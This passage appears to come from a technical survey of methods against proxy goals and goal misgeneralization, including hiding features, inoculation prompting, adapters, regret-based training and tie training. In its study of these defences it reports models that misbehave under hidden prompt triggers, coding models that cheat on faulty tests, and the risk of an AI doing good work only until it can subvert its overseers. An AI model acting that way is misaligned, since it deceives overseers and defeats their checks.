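Deleting every mention of cats from the data would therefore not hide the teacher's trait from the student. Two methods that are more targeted seem to work. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the transfer depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. One method is to leave these tokens out of training, which mostly prevents the transfer.

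The other method uses the teacher's internal activity. The prompt about cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the teacher's activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students trained on data from a teacher steered this way mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing the teacher's steering direction from the training data prevented the transfer. Both methods need more than the text, and a designer who doesn't suspect a trait would have no reason to look for its direction.

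These students may not acquire a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual tests can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference for owls from one in which the concept of an owl has merely become more active.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, leaves the training text alone and blocks a concept inside the model. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the method and compare it with several others. It has four steps:

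1. Record the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and find the main directions in which they differ.
2. Ask a person or another model to examine the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that match the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing those directions at certain layers.
4. Put the model into use without removing anything.

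In the third step, the activations h at a chosen layer become

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the selected directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. The gradient also passes through this operation and loses its component along those directions, so training can't strengthen any use of them beyond that point. As with linear erasure in smaller networks, the model may still represent the concept in some other form. And because the directions return after training, the method faces the same problem as a painted-over wall.

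Riché and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of training examples, each combining a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one set, the answers were in French and gave reckless advice about extreme sports. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. The researchers then tested the models on requests and open-ended questions outside the training data.

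On average, concept ablation was worse than *inoculation prompting*, which names the unwanted trait in the training prompt, at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. It did slightly better in three sets where a prompt could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait. However, Riché and colleagues found their directions with a separate component trained on the unwanted trait alone, so the original version might perform differently.

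### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining text is the closest equivalent to hiding the wall from an agent that has never encountered one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after removing documents on areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed the 8.42% of main pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A looser version passed some flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless.

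The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. When they had to judge possible answers to questions about the missing subject one at a time, they scored at about the level of chance. (Multiple-choice questions were less reliable, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.)

Filtering also remained effective when training continued. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning it much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Existing safeguards of that type typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of them, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

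The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt included them, because pretraining had given the models the general ability to read and reason about biology. Similarly, a model that had never seen a particular proxy might start using it after reading a short description.

Filtering seems unlikely to prevent a proxy goal. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for *propensities* such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. A tendency to please the user or pass tests by any means looks more like a propensity than like precise knowledge.

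Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) raise further problems in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. To remove an ability completely, developers must find almost all of the data that contributes to it, and nobody has a reliable way to trace abilities back to data. The model may also work out the missing information from harmless text. Some research suggests that removal can make unwanted behaviour harder to control later, because the model represents it less clearly.

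### Hiding what people are like

The most ambitious use of hiding would be to keep a model ignorant of people, so that it could not learn to tell them what they want to hear. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano doubted this plan for reasons beyond leaks and security through obscurity. He distinguished two ways a model could learn to predict a human's answer instead of giving an honest one.

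In the first case, the model already has a detailed picture of how people think and reuses it to answer questions. Hiding all information about people would prevent this, but some might leak through, and honest answering might have no use for it. Training could then produce a policy somewhere between honest answering and predicting people.

In the second, the model learns to translate its own understanding of the world into the way people understand it. Christiano did not think hiding could prevent this, because the training answers come from people and contain enough information to infer how people see the world. The designers can't remove those answers without giving up the training.

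A commenter on the post suggested using an adversary to check whether the model had learned the forbidden facts. According to the reply, researchers can measure how much a representation reveals about a feature that varies between examples, such as a wall or a brake light. But human nature is the same in every example, and they can't rerun the training in a world where people are different. They could train the adversary to answer questions about people, but it might learn the facts for itself. If they gave it too little time or computing power to do that, the model might be able to disguise the facts it had learned.

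Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the model understood both people and its own training. That assumption is more realistic for today's language models, because people wrote most of their pretraining text.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting does the opposite of hiding information. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, left the flawed answers unchanged, and dropped the request after training. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse when they removed the instruction that had produced their model's reasoning.

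One of their experiments involves a shortcut much like the ones in image classifiers. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 for positivity. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. When they told the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, its test accuracy improved greatly. The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

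The prompt had to describe the shortcut correctly. Specific prompts worked better than vague ones, and prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. Inoculation, like hiding, therefore requires someone to identify the proxy.

The probable explanation resembles blocking in animals. As in gradient starvation, the correction from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is here the model's probability for the answer shown. Suppose a model produces the unwanted behaviour with probability 0.05 normally and 0.9 when prompted to. The correction falls from 0.95 to 0.1 because the prompt already makes the behaviour likely. Training then changes the model much less, so the behaviour is less likely to become part of its ordinary responses.

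This predicts that a prompt works better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five comparisons. In the fifth, the pretrained model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts brought out the behaviour, but some still worked.

In another experiment, Gemma 2B was trained on mathematics problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model always agreed, so agreeing with the user was a perfect proxy for being right. Problems where the user was wrong would have shown the proxy failing. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

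### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in place but make it depend on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as code with security holes. Such training can make a model misbehave much more widely, for instance by lying or giving dangerous advice.

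The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Earlier work had found that training with this prompt reduces misbehaviour in ordinary tests. But the trained models also misbehaved under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and models trained on secure code did not.

The effect was stronger in a second experiment, whose training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, a model prompted in that format gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them gave the name in at most 1% of answers. The successfully inoculated models gave it nearly 100% of the time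 when the training instruction was restored. Many also gave it when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, though results varied widely between training runs.

Training a model on its own answers weakened the link between the inoculation prompt and misbehavior. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from either its own answers or another model's. When the exact inoculation prompt was used again, the version trained on its own answers misbehaved on 11.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% for the version trained on another model's. Similar but harmless prompts no longer triggered misbehavior in the version trained on its own answers.

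Any cue that marks the bad examples can have this effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when one of the questions mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A test that leaves out the cue will therefore miss the problem.

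Inoculation may still be worthwhile. Riché and colleagues cite a report that it reduced broad misbehaviour by 75–90% in one company's actual reinforcement learning. But they note that asking for bad behaviour during reinforcement learning can lead a model to try more of it, since the model generates its own training examples.

### Inoculation with a removable component

Riché and colleagues' alternative is to put the unwanted trait in a removable part of the network. They use *LoRA* adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can add to a model without changing the original ones. First, they train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits. During this stage, a layer with original weights W turns its input x into

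Wx + B_u A_u x + B_t A_t x

where B_u A_u is the frozen adapter with the unwanted trait and B_t A_t is the task adapter, the only part that training changes. Afterwards they discard the middle term. Since the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, the task adapter has less reason to learn it. In most of the nine sets, attaching the frozen adapter did reduce the model's initial error on the training data, as this explanation predicts.

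Unlike a prompt, an adapter can supply a trait that the original model lacks or refuses to show. In one training set, every answer was in French and encoded with a cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not use the cipher on request. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably acquire the cipher.

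The basic adapter also left fewer hidden triggers. Riché and colleagues tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. In the three sets they examined, these prompts brought out the unwanted trait in models trained with inoculation prompting, but the basic adapter added no such triggers. An automated search for harmful prompts in two of the sets also found none, although the researchers consider this weak evidence.

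The main side effect is that the model also loses some of the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues built two variants to reduce this loss. In the first, adjustable gates turn the inoculation adapter down for some inputs. In the second, the gates also turn the task adapter down whenever they turn the inoculation adapter up. Both variants kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The first had some weak triggers, and the second had several clear ones, though weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

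A control experiment leaves it unclear how selective the method is. An adapter with random weights made almost no difference, as expected. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, though it reduced the unwanted one much less than the proper adapter did. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have associated both traits with the adapter's presence, so both weakened when it was removed. Some of the basic adapter's effect could have the same cause.

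The advantage over other methods is also uncertain, because results varied widely across the nine sets. Developers need examples of the unwanted trait to train the inoculation adapter. They also have to choose a variant before the main training, with no reliable way to predict which will work best.

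## Hiding a proxy compared with training where it fails

Hiding and inoculation both require someone to identify the proxy before training. The main alternative leaves the proxy visible and adds situations in which following it loses reward. The designer has to produce such situations and reward the right behaviour in them, but doesn't have to know what the proxy is.

### How many counterexamples an agent needs

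Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, and it fell further when they did this in a larger share of levels.

Two percent of levels is enough, even though an agent that ignores the coins in them loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level on average. The agent already earns nearly all the points on the other 98%, so the advantage there is close to zero and further training on those levels changes its behavior little. Most of the remaining learning signal probably comes from levels where the agent ran past a coin. Training on these levels also weakens the habit of going right, which a mask can't affect.

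The maze agents were harder to correct because they kept using location as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. The region's size ranged from 1, the corner alone, to 16. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was already an imperfect guide to the cheese's location. One likely reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner of a small region ends up near the cheese anyway, so it loses little reward. To be useful, a counterexample has to make following the proxy substantially reduce the agent's reward.

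### Choosing levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this idea into a training method. Let V(π, ℓ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in level ℓ, with later rewards discounted. The policy's *regret* in that level is

max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret measures how much reward the agent missed compared with the best it could have done. If a perfect agent would earn 1 in a maze and this agent earns 0, its regret is 1. If walls make the cheese unreachable, every agent earns 0 and the regret is also 0.

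An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the agent goes to the cheese. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well, because the adversary could pick unsolvable mazes. When the researchers trained agents this way, the agents did not become competent in any levels.

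The theoretical results depend on *distinguishing levels*, in which some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the intended goal, so training there doesn't discourage the proxy goal.

When distinguishing levels are rare, ordinary training does little to correct a policy that pursues the proxy. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, such a policy loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Minimax regret training instead aims to minimize the policy's worst-case regret. If the adversary that chooses the levels can pick a distinguishing one every time, the proxy policy's regret may be as high as 1.

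An agent that observes the whole level could in principle have zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret therefore has at most 0.01 regret on any available level, so its reward after deployment is within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of those levels. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, because two levels may look the same but require different actions, and then no policy can avoid regret in both.

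### Experiments with regret

The researchers tested the method in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the agent's input showed the dish six times to make it a tempting proxy. The third was a version of Keys and Chests.

One regret-based method kept a store of 4,096 high-regret levels. It alternated between searching randomly drawn levels for new ones and training on stored ones. Another method also edited stored levels, for example by moving walls, and kept the results if their regret was high. Both require the best possible score in a level to calculate regret. The practical version used the highest score the agent had reached there, while an idealised version calculated the true maximum.

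With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner maze and Keys and Chests kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough, so CoinRun's 2% does not hold generally. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The editing method with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

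The other versions still failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. The simpler method can only replay levels it has already drawn, and the main editing method could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. A variant whose edits could move the cheese worked even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. Designers therefore don't have to name the proxy, but their level generator must be able to produce levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, which an editor that only moves walls cannot do if the cheese starts in the corner.

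In Keys and Chests, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high score there by chance. This makes the estimate of the best possible score too low, and the adversary fails to select the levels that would be most useful for training the agent. In the corner maze, some agents also did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

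The search for levels roughly doubled training time, from about 40 to 80 minutes in the first two mazes and from 60 to 110 in the third. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. The researchers acknowledge that designers may have specified the reward badly for these levels, which are unusual by design.

### When the new levels carry no reward

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a case in *CoinRun* between hiding the proxy and training with rewards where the proxy fails. Their agent could visit levels with randomly placed coins but never received a reward there.

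After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 of the new levels and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original levels and produced two possible reward functions, one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end and one that rewarded getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the coin function. The agent then trained on that function for another 100,000 steps.

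The agent that pursued the function the person chose collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a simple policy that always moved right. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without the person's choice, collected it in 65.4%. The improvement is moderate, but it required only one bit of human feedback. The approach depends on the algorithm including the intended goal among its proposals.

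### Training on ties

Many language models learn from comparisons in which a judge marks one of two answers as better. Such a model can learn to favour long or flattering answers because these have usually been the better ones. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies this in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on the comparisons.

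In their simplified version, the model scores an answer with a weighted sum of the answer's features. The *margin* m is the difference between the preferred answer's score and the other's, multiplied by a constant, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). They prove that the model will generally put some weight on a proxy even if the judge cares only about quality. This can happen because preferred answers have more of the proxy on average, or because the proxy correlates with features that matter. More comparisons from the same source only make the model's estimate of that weight more precise.

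Their remedy is to add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the proxy. A coin flip decides which answer the training data marks as better. The average loss on a tie is

½ [log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)]

which is lowest at m = 0. If the model favours the longer answer by a margin of 2, a label that agrees with it pushes the margin up with strength 0.12, but one that disagrees pushes it down with strength 0.88. The weight on length therefore shrinks on average. The weight on quality gets no direct push, because the two answers don't differ in quality.

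A formula bounds the effect in the simplest case. Let a be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, λ the variance of each proxy feature's differences in those comparisons, and σ² the same variance in the ties. Ties multiply the overall size of the proxy weights by at most

aλ / (aλ + (1 − a)σ²)

If σ² is five times λ, as in one of the team's experiments, and 30% of pairs are ties, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 0.32. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the team's post about the work, reports that ties did cut the weights to a third in linear models. Removing the weights completely would require a training set of only ties, from which the model would learn nothing about quality.

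The formula assumes small margins and fixed features, but the method also helped in networks where neither assumption holds. In a small neural network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70%.

The team also trained a small Llama model to recommend hotels. The right choice depended on price, distance and rating, while details such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with quality. When that correlation was reversed, training with ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7%. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 92%. The extra training data from the ties doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the same number of ties with little contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy to only 77%.

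Some ties are much more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie can even increase reliance on proxies. The features are correlated, so when a tie changes one weight, the ordinary comparisons may shift other weights in an unhelpful direction. An effective rule that needed little computation was to pick the ties on which the existing model most strongly favoured one answer. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random.

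A commenter on the post objected that changing the dataset to weaken the correlation seemed "somewhat like cheating". The reply was that ties are an especially easy way to change it. The designer doesn't have to list the proxies, since ties discourage the model from relying on any feature that happens to differ between the paired answers. But somebody must recognise that the two answers are equally good, so ties can teach the model to ignore only the superficial tricks that the judge sees through, and even a careful judge may miss some. Producing reliable ties in large numbers is also an open problem.

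### What removing a feature costs

Hiding a feature can reduce accuracy even when that feature adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain this with a small example. Suppose the right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are intended features, and the proxy is s = z₁ + kz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

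The learner chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit this example, as gradient descent tends to do in simple models. Without the proxy, it gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, because z₂ never varies in training. With the proxy, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Since s contains kz₂, this gives z₂ an effective weight of k.

When both learners are tested on z₁ = z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4. The learner without the proxy predicts 2, while the learner with the proxy predicts 4 if k is 2 and 0 if k is −2. Whether hiding helps therefore depends on how the proxy relates to the intended features in directions that training never covered. Khani and Liang prove that hiding can reduce accuracy even when the proxy and the right answer are statistically independent.

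In practice, average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.7% to 92.1% on a handwritten-digit task, from 83.5% to 82.5% at telling whether celebrities wore lipstick, and from 90.1% to 89.0% at detecting toxic comments. In the first two tasks, the proxy was a separate label supplied with the picture, so removing it did not damage the picture.

The averages hide large differences between groups. In the lipstick task, the proxy was whether the person wore earrings. Removing it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. Someone who wants to prevent a proxy goal would accept that trade, because accuracy improves where the proxy gives the wrong answer. The networks had only 1,000 labelled examples, and on the digit task the loss of accuracy shrank when they had more.

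Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy in the two picture tasks by using the model trained with the proxy to label 50,000 more examples, then training a second model without the proxy on those labels. This would be risky as a defence against proxy goals because, in their linear theory, the second model learns to reconstruct the proxy from the other features and so makes the same predictions as the first.

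These results come from classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. How much hiding a proxy hurts an agent's performance seems to depend on the task. Hiding the opponent's paddle did not measurably hurt the Pong agent, but coding models solved fewer legitimate tasks when they couldn't see the tests.

### What the training data cannot settle

Suppose the coin is beside the wall in every CoinRun level. Let C be 1 when the agent reaches the coin and Z be 1 when it reaches the wall, and let R be the reward. Two causal models fit every level:

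- R = 10C, so the coin causes the reward and the wall is the proxy.
- R = 10Z, so the wall causes the reward and the coin is the proxy.

Because C and Z are always equal in training, both models predict the same data. Their predictions differ only under an intervention that separates C from Z. If someone moves the coin and the agent reaches the wall but not the coin, the first model predicts a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 10. As in Alavi's proof for classifiers, a method that uses only the training data will protect the wrong feature in one of the two cases.

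Langosco and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and often can't determine which of several is the true one. Khani and Liang prove a related result for classifiers. Even when the proxy values and right answers are the same in training and testing, removing the proxy can help on one test set and hurt on another, depending on the other features. So a designer can't decide whether to hide a feature just by checking how strongly it correlates with the answer.

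Every successful method therefore adds information from outside the original data. Hiding adds the designer's belief that the wall is the proxy. Counterexamples add information from the reward function, which always rewarded coins, although this is visible only when the coin and wall are apart. Ties add the judge's opinion that two answers are equally good, and ACE added a person's choice between two pictures.

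An agent can learn the wrong goal if the designer is mistaken about any of these facts. The reward will not show the error if the designer hides the coin by mistake. If the reward is wrong in a counterexample, training will strengthen the wrong behaviour.

### Choosing between them

The table compares hiding a proxy with adding levels where it fails and with training on ties.

| | Hiding | Levels where the proxy fails | Ties |
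|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Which feature is the proxy | What to reward when the proxy fails | When two answers are equally good |
| What training needs | An input that allows clean removal | A simulator or another source of such levels | Pairs that differ in the proxy |
| Visible features the task doesn't need | Works if nothing else reveals them | Works | Works for features of an answer |
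| Places and habits of action | Mostly out of reach | Works | Reaches habits such as writing long answers |
| Steps the task requires, such as collecting keys | Harms the task | Works if the levels make excess costly | No clear equivalent |
| Main cost | Lost information, and an untrained response if the feature returns | Up to twice the training time in the maze experiments | Judging the pairs, and some remaining reliance |

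If a designer has a good simulator and a reliable reward, adding levels where the proxy fails is usually better than hiding it. This approach applies to more kinds of proxy, and the agent learns what to do when the proxy is visible and misleading.

Hiding a proxy becomes more attractive when nobody can produce a training level where the proxy fails before the system is deployed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that its method may then need different assumptions. The post on tie training describes the worrying possibility that, for most of training, an AI system's best way to appear successful is to do good work, and that this changes only once the system can subvert its overseers. Developers may be unable or unwilling to stage that situation realistically. Withholding the information that the system would need to manage appearances doesn't require staging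 it, although Christiano's worries about leaks still apply.

Hiding also has an advantage when the reward is wrong in the same cases where the proxy fails. For example, training a coding model on more tasks with faulty tests would teach it to cheat, because automatic grading rewards any code that passes. Hiding the tests makes cheating harder without anyone having to detect it.

A third case is a feature that can stay hidden permanently, like the opponent in Pong. Deleting such a feature removes its direct influence completely, whereas counterexamples and ties usually only reduce a proxy's influence.

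A designer who can mask a feature but can't build counterexamples could also mask it only some of the time. One experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* used the number of emojis in an answer as the proxy and made ties by pairing the better answer with a copy that had no emojis. Similarly, an agent could train on CoinRun levels where the wall is visible in half and painted over in the rest, with the same reward in both.

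In the single-layer network used earlier to compare deleting with randomising, the two kinds of level require w_c + w_z = 1 and w_c = 1, so the wall's weight w_z must be 0. A deeper network could instead learn to predict a reward whenever a coin or a wall is present, which fits both kinds of level but would still lead the agent to a wall with no coin beside it. The agent would also keep its habit of going right.
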